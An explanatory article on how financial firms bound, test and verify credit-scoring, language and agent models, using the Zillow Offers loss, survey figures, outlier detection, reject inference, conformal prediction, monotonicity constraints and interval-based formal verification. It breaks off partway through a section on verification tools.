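# Bounding, testing and checking AI models for surprising behaviour before relying on them in financial decisions

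## What must be known before a model is relied on

Banks, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence models to grant loans, price risk, move money and place orders. A model here is any system that turns data into an estimate, a decision or an action. Before relying on one, a firm needs to know how accurate it is and how it might behave unexpectedly. Accuracy is easier to measure, but a model that is right on average can still go badly wrong for one group of customers, or in a market that has changed since the model was trained. Firms guard against this in four main ways: they limit which cases the model handles and what it is allowed to do, test it on cases with known outcomes, search for behaviour that contradicts their expectations, and compare it with simpler versions of itself.

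### The Zillow case

Zillow Offers, a service of the American property company Zillow, bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them, so every purchase depended on a forecast of the resale price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced with its third-quarter results that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated.

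Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down averages roughly $31,000 per home bought. The homes it sold brought in about $387,000 each, so the error was roughly 8% of the price. It was probably larger, since a write-down counts only the shortfall below what Zillow paid and leaves out any profit it had planned on. An 8% error on one house is unremarkable, but Zillow's errors on thousands of houses were mostly in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out.

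The best chance of showing the problem was an out-of-time test, in which reviewers compare a model's forecasts with what happened after the period the model learned from. Run monthly on new resales, it could have shown that the forecasts were starting to err mostly in one direction. But Zillow was buying about three homes for each one it sold, so most of its recent forecasts had no resale price to check them against. And no test on past sales can reveal a market turn that had not yet appeared in them. A cap on purchases until enough resales had confirmed the forecasts would have bounded the loss, though it would not have improved the forecasts.

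A check on the model could not have revealed some of Zillow's reasons for closing its home-buying business. The company also concluded that the business needed too much equity capital and would earn a far lower return than it had imagined, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow's release does not describe the forecasting model or how it was tested, so it doesn't show whether the company skipped a check or ran one and went ahead anyway.

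### Scoring models, language models and agents

A scoring model gives each case a number, such as a price for a house or the probability that a borrower defaults. Developers build it by training: they take past cases with known outcomes, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's outputs fit those outcomes closely. In the simplest kind of credit model, a logistic regression, the parameters are weights:

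log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default and each x is an input, such as income. Anyone can see from the weight on income whether a higher income raises or lowers the estimate, and how strongly.

That stops being true for more complex scoring models. A decision tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is under $40,000 or whether they missed a payment in the past year, until each applicant reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. In gradient boosting, a common method, the software adds trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums the results. With 500 trees of 16 leaves each, the model holds 8,000 leaf values, and one applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. A person can read any one of the trees but not their sum. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto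 and Zhang, 2024) explains that the advantage of such models is that they capture interactions between inputs that simpler models may miss. Odd behaviour can also go unnoticed in those interactions.

Financial firms use language models to read documents, judge cases or advise. A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each. Developers train it to predict the next word fragment in a very large body of text, then train it further on example answers and ratings of answers so that it follows instructions. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one, and the process repeats. A model can have billions of parameters, and no single parameter represents a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income".

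An agent is a language model or trading program that can take actions, such as paying or placing orders, without a person approving each one. Usually, an ordinary program gives a language model a goal and a list of tools, such as a payment system. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model continues from there. An agent's actions therefore depend partly on results from the outside world, and if one step is odd, the next step starts from it.

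In all of these systems, the code specifies how the numbers combine, but the numbers themselves come from data and nobody chose them individually. A reader can work out the behaviour of a small logistic regression by hand. For the other models, the practical way to learn what a model does with a case is usually to run it on that case. Agents are a partial exception because the surrounding program determines which tools an agent can use, so a reviewer can often tell from the code what the agent will be unable to do, though not what it will do.

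So the evidence has to come mostly from testing the model on cases it has not seen. Developers train the model on part of their data and hold back the rest for testing, because a model could score well on its training data by memorising it. A random split is still a mild test, because the held-back cases come from the same months as the training cases. An out-of-time test is harder because it uses cases from a different period.

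Validation is a review of whether a model works for its purpose and where it fails, done by people who did not build it. (Machine-learning engineers call the cases they use to choose between versions of a model a "validation set", but that choice is part of development.) According to Sudjianto and Zhang, developers can do some of the early validation work themselves, but independent reviewers must then examine it critically.

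### How widely financial firms use AI

The newest official figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75% of respondents in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Some of that rise may come from changes in who answered and what the regulators asked. The results also cover only the participating firms, not the whole sector, a caution that Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) repeats.

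Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions on automation, 80% had agents in use. Most agents had little freedom. DIGIT reported that 80% of the firms used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

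These are shares of firms, and one firm can appear in several of them. A bank with a single rule-bound agent counts the same as a bank with a thousand, so the figures don't show what fraction of loans or payments goes through without human involvement. They may also leave out the most familiar kind of automation, a conventional scoring model that approves loans by itself, since few people would call that an agent.

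Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of the systems they built themselves but only 24% of those they bought. The percentages may be shares of firms rather than systems, but the gap is wide either way. Bought-in systems made up 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, so firms depend more heavily on outside suppliers where a failure would matter most. Only about half of firms reported ongoing monitoring.

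Surveys elsewhere also find financial firms using or testing AI agents, though their samples and questions differ. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms worldwide are experimenting with agentic AI. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 30% were using agents and another 25% were piloting them.

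### The example loan model

An invented case makes the checks easier to follow. A lender offers personal loans and has a scoring model that estimates, for each applicant, the probability p of default. A repaid loan earns the lender $600. A default loses it $6,000. The expected profit on one loan is then

600 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p = 600 − 6,600p

which is zero at p = 600/6,600, or about 9.1%. If the estimates are right, the lender should approve applicants below that line and refuse those above it. (Real loans differ in size, and lenders recover part of what they are owed. The example ignores both.)

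One default wipes out the earnings from ten repaid loans, so some mistakes cost far more than others. If the model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 9.0% and the true chance is 9.2%, the lender loses an expected $7 or so by approving the loan. If the estimate is 3% and the true chance is 15%, the expected loss is $390. The lender can therefore tolerate a good deal of imprecision near the approval threshold, but not many confident low estimates that are wrong.

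### What counts as a surprise

A surprise is an output or action that contradicts an expectation written down before the test and is large enough to change a decision. The expectation is written down first because people are good at explaining a strange result once they have seen it. Barton's remark about unpredictability describes a surprise in the everyday sense. Zillow could have made it checkable by writing down beforehand, for example, that its average error on resales would stay within 3% in any month.

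For the loan model, the lender might write that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, must never raise the predicted probability of default. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend inputs with this kind of steady direction, and income is their example. A reviewer then takes real applications, adds $2,000 to the income in each and runs them again. If one applicant's predicted probability rises from 3.0% to 3.1%, this violates the expectation, but the lender would approve the loan either way, and the reviewer records it in the log. If another applicant's rises from 8.9% to 9.3%, the reviewer counts it as a surprise because the higher income has turned an approval into a refusal.

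Ordinary error is different, because a stated error rate already allows for it. One default by a borrower with a 5% predicted probability of default does not show that the model is wrong, since about five in every hundred such borrowers should default. Among 1,000 of them, the lender expects 50 defaults and a profit of $270,000. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so any count between 36 and 64 would be unremarkable. Ninety-one defaults would be far outside that range and enough for the loans as a group to start losing money. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so the lender should write down a wider range before the results arrive.

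A model can predict the total correctly and still be wrong about some groups of borrowers. Suppose the 1,000 loans produce the predicted 50 defaults, but 15 of them are among 60 self-employed borrowers under 30, where the model predicted three. Those 60 loans lose $63,000. A reviewer will catch this only if someone wrote down expected results for slices, meaning subsets of loans that share some features, as well as for all the loans together.

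For an agent, the expectation often concerns a single action and allows no errors. If the lender has written that an agent must never pay an account outside an approved list, one such payment violates that expectation.

The worst failures may be ones that nobody thought to write an expectation about. Broad expectations can catch some of these, for example that two nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical scores. When a reviewer finds odd behaviour that no expectation covers, it is sensible to write one then and test it on fresh cases. Supervisors leave most of this to the firm. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to performance that "deviates meaningfully from expectations", and each bank sets its own thresholds.

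The four checks apply to the example loan model as follows. The lender sets limits by deciding which applicants the model may score and which loans it may approve without a person. Reviewers test the model by comparing its predicted defaults with actual defaults among later borrowers. To find surprises, they search for applicants whom the model moves across the 9.1% line for a reason the lender had ruled out. They also compare the model with simplified versions of itself to find the applicants on whom the versions disagree and to see whether the extra complexity is justified.

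## Setting limits on the inputs a model may judge

A lender cannot test a model on every possible applicant, so it has to state in advance which applicants the model may judge. These are the input limits in the model's operating envelope, the stated range of inputs, conditions and actions within which the firm may rely on the model. Ordinary software has to enforce them by checking each application before the model scores it and sending any that fails elsewhere, such as to a person.

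### A range for each input

The simplest limit is a minimum and a maximum for each input. The lender in the example might let the model judge only applicants aged 21 to 75 with incomes between $15,000 and $250,000. Such limits usually come from the training data. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a common rule based on the interquartile range, which is the gap between the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. The rule flags anything more than 1.5 times that gap below the lower value or above the upper one. A person then checks whether a flagged income is real or mistyped. For a language model that reads payslips, the equivalent would be limits on the type, language and length of the document.

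Range checks take little computation and catch many obvious errors, such as a monthly income entered in the field for annual income. With many inputs, though, they also flag ordinary people. If each of 20 unrelated inputs has a range that holds 99% of the training cases, only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the cases fall inside all 20 ranges.

Range checks also miss odd combinations of inputs. An application that gives the applicant's age as 23 and work history as 30 years must contain an error or a lie, but it passes every range check because each value is plausible on its own.

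### Distance from the typical case

The Mahalanobis distance catches some of these combinations because it takes account of how inputs vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of an applicant's inputs, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. For two inputs with correlation r, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

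d² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a model's inputs are income and total credit limit, which have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant whose income and credit limit are both two standard deviations above the mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance, d², of 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. For a second applicant with the same income but a credit limit two standard deviations below the mean, d² is 14.4/0.36, or 40. Both would pass a range check set at three standard deviations. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, 99% of applicants have a d² below 9.2, so a lender using that cutoff would let the model judge the first applicant and flag the second.

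The formula assumes that the data form a single cloud shaped like an ellipse, but loan data often don't. Incomes have a long upper tail, and most people have no missed payments. If the borrowers fall into two separate groups, such as students and mid-career homeowners, the average lies between them, and an applicant near that average gets a very small distance despite resembling neither group. The lender can take logarithms of income and set the threshold from distances measured on held-back cases instead of from the normal distribution. Setting the threshold this way corrects the number of false alarms, but an applicant between the two groups still gets a small distance.

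When there are many inputs, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest first applying principal component analysis, which replaces the inputs with a smaller number of combinations that preserve most of the variation. This can hide unusual cases. In the example, the sum of income and credit limit carries 90% of the variation and the difference carries 10%. If the lender keeps only the sum, the applicant at (2, −2) has a sum of zero and looks average. This applicant is unusual because of the difference, which the lender left out, so the lender should also check how much of each case the reduction discards.

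### Neighbours and density

Other methods make no assumption about the overall shape of the data. The most direct method measures how far an applicant is from, say, the tenth most similar borrower in the training data, and flags applicants when that distance is unusually large. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around the applicant with how crowded they are around the applicant's neighbours, so it can allow for groups of different density. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen inputs and counts the splits needed to separate a case from the others, since unusual cases need fewer.

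Neighbour distances depend on choices that the data can't settle, such as how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment. Different choices give different neighbours. None of these detectors uses repayment outcomes, so they can flag an applicant for an oddity unrelated to default. They can also pass an applicant whose employer is about to close if the application form has no field for that.

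### Almost every case can count as an extrapolation

A stricter rule would admit an applicant only if the training data surround that applicant. This means that the case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, or equivalently that some weighted average of training cases reproduces it exactly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show why this rule fails. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 inputs, that is around 11 trillion training points. The theorem describes a limit, so the figure only indicates the scale.

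Their experiments show the same steep decline on real data. They took three standard collections of images, reduced each image to a few numbers by random projection, and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 10 numbers per image, the share was 81% to 89%. It fell to between 12% and 48% with 20 numbers, and to at most 22% with 30. The relevant number of inputs is the number left after removing any that are exact linear combinations of others, so a field for total debt does not add to it if the form already lists each debt.

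A lender that admitted only applicants inside the hull would therefore turn away nearly everyone once its model used many inputs. The model could still be right about some of those people. Balestriero and colleagues point out that image models perform extremely well on cases outside the hull, and conclude that being inside or outside it does not indicate how well a model generalises. Distance may still be useful, since one applicant can be just outside the hull and another very far from any past borrower.

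How a model behaves far from its training data depends partly on its type. Tree-based models cannot extrapolate beyond the values they were trained on (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, *Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024), whereas a logistic regression can. If the highest income in the training data is $250,000, a boosted-tree model treats an income of $5 million as though it were $250,000. A logistic regression extrapolates the trend it fitted and may predict a default probability close to zero. No data from similar borrowers supports either prediction.

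### Refused applicants leave no outcomes

So far the training data have served as the reference for what is normal, but for loans those data have a large gap. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it knows least about the kinds of people it has refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name that *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) traces to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The paper also gives the example of bail, where no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

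A lender should set a model's input limits around the cases with known outcomes rather than around all applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined 1.8 million loan applications made in 2014 to LendingClub, an American online lender, which funded about 12% of them. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. Limits set around all applicants would admit people with a score of 600, although LendingClub had no 2014 repayment record for anyone with a score that low.

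Kozodoi and colleagues could test models on the full range of applicants because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models on accepted loans and measured how well they ranked borrowers, on a standard scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Testing on accepted loans alone gave a score that was off by about 0.12 from the result on the random sample. With simulated borrowers, the same kind of test gave an estimate that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

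More data on accepted borrowers cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) makes this uncertainty explicit by assuming a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded features. In the example loan model, suppose that 5% of accepted borrowers with a certain profile default, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the odds for refused applicants with the same profile are between half and double that, their default rate is between 2.6% and 9.5%. That range includes the 9.1% approval line, so the lender can't tell whether refusing them was right. Someone also has to justify the choice of "double", because it can't be worked out from the records of accepted borrowers.

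### Guessing the missing outcomes, or paying to observe them

Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes of refused applicants. One crude version labels them all as defaults. Others label them with a model trained on accepted applicants, or give extra weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble them.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine such methods with ignoring refused applicants, and tested all of them on the random sample. Only four did better on average than ignoring refusals. When the lender approves between 20% and 40% of applicants, 23.9% of the loans approved by a model that ignored refusals would have been bad. Labelling every refusal as bad raised this to 31.4%, reweighting lowered it to 23.5%, and the researchers' own method lowered it to 22.1%. That method first uses an isolation forest to discard the refused applicants who are least and most like the accepted ones,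 and this filtering contributed the largest part of its gain. Outlier detection also helps in *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which combines it with confident labelling and finds a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

Estimated outcomes for refused applicants were more useful for testing than for training. Kozodoi and colleagues used the old model's probabilities of default to draw random outcomes for these applicants. They then tested the new model on accepted and refused applicants together and averaged the results over many draws. The error in the ranking measure fell from about 0.12 to 0.01. The method depends on the old probabilities being roughly right, although in simulations even badly distorted ones gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants.

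Bücker's results are less encouraging about what statistics can recover when approval depends on the outcome itself. He re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written, which used 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The method needed a characteristic that helps to predict repayment but has no separate influence on approval, and the study had used months at the current address. Bücker found that this hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 where the usual standard is 10. After weighting, the data held about as much information as 154 applications. None of the other 12 characteristics met both conditions, which he argues was to be expected because a lender that predicts default well will use every characteristic that helps.

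The alternative is for the lender to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse and record whether they repay. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this on three real datasets and found that approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to diagnose how badly the lender's own decisions were distorting its data, at almost no cost. In their experiments, ordinary accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would stop the experiment, even though approving some improved the quality of its refusals.

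The cost would be higher for the example lender. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, 20% of whom would default, but approves 200 of them at random. It would expect to lose $720 per loan, or $144,000 in total, and its estimate of the default rate would still have a standard error of nearly three percentage points. About 40 of the borrowers would default, which would harm them too.

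Choosing carefully which outcomes to obtain can reduce uncertainty more for the same money. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes, then revealed some of them, starting with those that were most uncertain and mattered most to the size of the worst errors. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about those errors, compared with 16% when he chose at random. These outcomes already existed, whereas a refused applicant has none unless another lender made the loan. The closest equivalent for a bank would be to obtain repayment records from a credit bureau.

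Traders have an easier version of the problem because they can still see the market price after declining an order. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* tracks the market on decentralised crypto exchanges after a trading program rejects a trade. The market might still have moved differently if the trade had gone ahead, especially if the order was large enough to affect the price.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

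The distance checks use only an applicant's inputs. Conformal prediction uses the model's record of errors, and gives each new case a set of possible answers in place of a single one. For loans, the set can contain "repays", "defaults", both or neither. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. The lender sets aside loans with known outcomes that the model did not train on, say 999 of them.
2. It gives each loan a score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the model put the chance of default at 4%, the score is 0.04 if the borrower repaid and 0.96 if the borrower defaulted.
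3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of loans and α is the error rate it will accept. For 95% coverage this is 1,000 × 0.95, so the 950th score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new applicant, it works out the score that each possible answer would have, and keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

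If the new loan is drawn in the same way as the 999, the set then contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the loan's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 950 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both answers.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) states this condition and cautions that coverage on average may not be enough to make the sets useful. Lending breaks exchangeability because the economy changes between the old loans and the new ones, and because the old loans include only people whom the lender accepted.

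### When defaults are rare

If 5% of borrowers default, a procedure that always answers "repays" has 95% coverage and misses every defaulter. Conformal prediction can do the same. Suppose 950 of the 999 borrowers repaid, 49 defaulted, and the model's estimated chance of default never exceeds 40%. Everyone who repaid has a score of at most 0.40 and everyone who defaulted has a score of at least 0.60, so the 950th score is at most 0.40. The answer "defaults" can enter a set only if its score is no higher than the 950th, but its score is always at least 0.60, so it is never included.

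Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same failure on real data. They ran 3,150 tests on 15 datasets, including card defaults in Taiwan, German credit data, and 284,807 card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent. In the worst cases, the standard method covered less than 1% of the rare class.

The fix is to set a separate threshold for each outcome, using only past defaulters for "defaults" and only past repayers for "repays". Singh and colleagues found that this raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points, but the average includes medical and industrial data, so the gain for a particular loan book may differ. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports a similar success in detecting financial crime. Across three models and four target levels,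 the prediction sets included the correct answer for 86.6% to 99.8% of illicit cases, meeting or exceeding the target each time.

Each outcome needs a minimum number of past cases, which *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives as 1/α − 1, or 19 defaulters for 95% coverage. With fewer, every set contains "defaults", so that answer carries no information. Even with 49 defaulters, the threshold would by chance cover less than 91% of later defaulters about one time in twenty.

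For the example loan model, suppose the separate thresholds put "defaults" in the set of anyone whose predicted probability is at least 3%, and "repays" in the set of anyone at 12% or below. Among 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom would default, the results might look like this:

| Predicted probability of default | Applicants | Would default | Answers in the set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 5,000 | 25 | Repays | Approve |
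| 3% to 9.1% | 3,525 | 195 | Both | Send to a person |
| 9.1% to 12% | 800 | 80 | Both | Send to a person |
| Above 12% | 675 | 200 | Defaults | Refuse |

The sets miss 25 of the 500 defaulters, the 5% that the lender agreed to accept. That 5% is a share of defaulters, not of approved loans. Here the 25 are only 0.5% of the 5,000 approvals, so they do little damage. If the model had automatically approved only 200 applicants, including the same 25, then 12.5% of those loans would default and the group would lose money.

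Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that a case is unusual, and send the case to a person. But with this score, an unusual applicant often won't produce an empty set. The score depends only on the predicted probability, so if the model gives someone unlike any past borrower a 1% chance of default, the set contains "repays" and the lender approves the loan. A lender that uses conformal prediction therefore still needs to check the inputs.

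### When conditions change

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust as outcomes arrive. Singh and colleagues mention adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès for conditions that change over time. After each outcome, it updates the error rate that it uses to set the threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, one miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.05%, which makes the next set wider. Each correct set raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, so it takes 19 correct sets to undo one miss.

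This does not require exchangeability. The working rate can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every answer and cannot miss, and above 1 the set is empty and always misses. Its increases and decreases must therefore nearly cancel over time, which keeps the average miss rate near the target. With these settings, the gap after T outcomes is at most 0.96/(0.01 × T), which is 38 percentage points after a trading year of 250 days and about 4 points after ten years. These are worst cases, so a trading firm should measure the actual miss rate on its own past data. It should also check its worst weeks separately, because the long-run average can be 5% even if there are no misses in calm markets and a run of them in a crash.

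The method suits daily forecasts of market risk better than lending. A trader learns the outcome the next day, but a lender may wait a year or more for a default, and by then it has approved many more loans under the old threshold.

### What happens to a case outside the limits

The lender has three main options when an applicant falls outside the limits set for the model. It can refuse the loan, which is simple but turns away good customers and prevents the lender from learning about similar applicants. It can apply a simpler rule, such as offering a small loan only if the applicant's debts are below a third of their income, but that rule needs its own evidence. Or it can send the case to a person, which costs money and helps only if the person decides well.

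Singh and colleagues derive the highest price worth paying for that review by dividing the cost of the errors avoided by the number of cases sent to a person. In the table above, a lender that used the 9.1% line alone would approve 220 defaulters, at $6,000 each, and refuse 1,195 people who would have repaid, at $600 each in lost earnings. Those errors would cost about $2.04 million. If a person reviewed the middle groups, errors in the remaining automatic decisions would cost $435,000. Dividing the saving of about $1.6 million by 4,325 reviews gives a break-even price of about $370 per review.

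That figure assumes that reviewers are always right, which is unlikely for cases the model could not separate well. If reviewers misjudge a fifth of the defaulters and a fifth of the repayers, the break-even price falls to about $180. At an error rate of 39%, it falls to zero.

### Choosing the threshold

A lender still has to decide how unusual a case must be before the model stops judging it, and a risk-coverage curve can help. The lender sorts held-back cases from most to least trusted, for example by distance from the training data, and plots the error rate on the cases the model would decide as their share grows from zero to 100%. Coverage here means the share of cases the model decides, unlike in conformal prediction. The lender then picks the largest share at which the error rate is still acceptable.

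The average can hide a bad group at the far end. Suppose the lender sorts 10,000 later loans by distance, and the model predicts a 5% default rate throughout:

| Loans, sorted by distance | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Default rate in this group | Default rate up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 9,000 | 450 | 460 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Next 500 | 25 | 35 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Farthest 500 | 25 | 70 | 14.0% | 5.7% |

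The farthest 500 loans default at 14% and lose about $162,000, so the lender should let the model judge only the closest 95% of cases. The cumulative rate hides this loss because it stays well below the 9.1% break-even point even when every loan is included, so the lender should look at each added group as well as the running average. It should then check the cut-off on fresh loans, because it chose the cut-off after seeing these results. Even the fresh loans will include only people the lender approved. If it refused most of the unusual applicants in the past, the far end of the curve will be based on a few whom it had some reason to trust.

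## Setting limits on what a model may decide or do

Input limits restrict which applicants the model may assess. The lender also needs limits on the model's output and on the actions that follow from it. The lender can build some of these into the model during training, but has to enforce the rest with ordinary software outside the model that checks each decision before it takes effect.

### Constraints inside a tree model

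A monotonicity constraint forces a model's output to move in only one direction as an input rises. All else equal, one more missed payment can raise the predicted probability of default or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. A similar constraint on income would rule out the earlier surprise in which an extra $2,000 turned an approval into a refusal. The constraint would apply to every applicant, whereas a test that varies one input covers only the applicants a reviewer tries.

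In a boosted-tree model, the training software enforces the constraint as it builds each tree. If a possible split separates applicants with fewer than two missed payments from those with two or more, the software rejects it when the second group would get the lower risk value. It also has to stop later splits from breaking the constraint. If the two branches get values of 0.2 and 0.6, the software can cap all values below the first branch at the midpoint, 0.4, and make 0.4 the minimum below the second. If no single tree lowers the risk when missed payments rise, the sum of the trees can't either.

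The constraint could make the model less accurate by preventing it from using real patterns. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured this loss of accuracy on five public datasets, using three software libraries to train models with and without constraints. On about a million LendingClub loans, with three of the eight inputs constrained, the standard ranking measure fell by an average of 0.1%. The loss was largest on a set of about 10,500 Polish companies, with 41 of 64 inputs constrained, where the ranking measure fell by 2.4% and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%. The rise in squared error matters more to a lender that compares each probability with a fixed cutoff such as 9.1%. The 2.4% fall also understates the loss, because guessing scores 0.5 on the ranking measure, not zero. A 2.4% fall from 0.90 removes about 5% of a model's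 advantage over guessing.

Constraining an input in the wrong direction reduces a model's performance much more than constraining it in the right one. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, the ranking measure fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the correct constraints. Koklev therefore advises leaving an input unconstrained if its effect is unclear. Age is an example, since default risk can be high for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers.

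Holding "everything else equal" may also not be enough when inputs change together. If the loan model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, a pay rise changes both. With a constraint on income alone, the change in the ratio could still raise the predicted risk, so the lender has to constrain every input that it calculates from income. The constraint also controls only the direction of a change, not its size, so one more missed payment could still raise an applicant's predicted risk from 3% to 15%.

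### Constraints inside a neural network

A neural network has no splits to restrict, but developers can forbid negative weights. This guarantees that the output never falls when an input rises, but it also prevents the usual kind of network from learning a curve that flattens out. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) left the weights free and added a training penalty for any slope in the wrong direction. They then ran an optimisation program to try to prove that no violation remained. If it failed, they multiplied the penalty by ten and trained the network again.

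On LendingClub loans with 28 inputs, five of them constrained, the certified network classified 65.2% of loans correctly, compared with 65.1% for a network with no negative weights and 63.7% for constrained boosted trees. The extra freedom therefore barely improved accuracy over the simpler network on this data. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) applies the same kind of certification to credit-scoring networks that process inputs separately and add up the results.

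Liu and colleagues also show why varying one input at a time is a weak substitute for the proof. In a network that predicted reoffending, one person's predicted risk moved in the right direction when each constrained input changed separately, but rose when several of those inputs fell together.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is the general name for such proofs. A verification program takes a model, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. It may instead find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time before doing either.

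The simplest method is interval propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. Take a tiny network with one input, x, which is an applicant's debt burden on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output, p, is the predicted probability of default in percent:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.2)

p = 4 + 6h₁ − 5h₂

The lender wants to prove that p stays below 9.1 for every x, so that debt burden alone never causes a refusal:

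1. Since x is between 0 and 1, h₁ is also between 0 and 1.
2. Since x − 0.2 is between −0.2 and 0.8, h₂ is between 0 and 0.8.
3. The highest value of p comes from h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which gives 10. The lowest comes from h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.8, which gives 0.

The upper bound of 10% is above the approval line, so the proof fails, even though the network's actual output ranges only from 4% to 6%. The bound is loose because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with a value of h₂ that occurs only when x is 0.2 or less, and no applicant has both. A simpler example is x − x, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, treating the two terms as independent gives a range of −1 to 1.

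Splitting the region tightens the bounds. For x from 0 to 0.5, the same three steps give a maximum of 7%, and for x from 0.5 to 1 they give 8.5%. Both are below 9.1%, which proves the property. The lender could have seen this from a graph because the model has only one input, but it can't graph a model with 20 inputs, and halving the range of each input just once would create more than a million regions.

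### How large a model can be verified

In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) check whether changing a protected characteristic, such as age group, ever changes a network's decision. They split regions only where a proof has failed, and carry formulas through the network along with the numbers so that terms like x − x can cancel. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) checks a similar property, but only for decisions the network makes with enough confidence.

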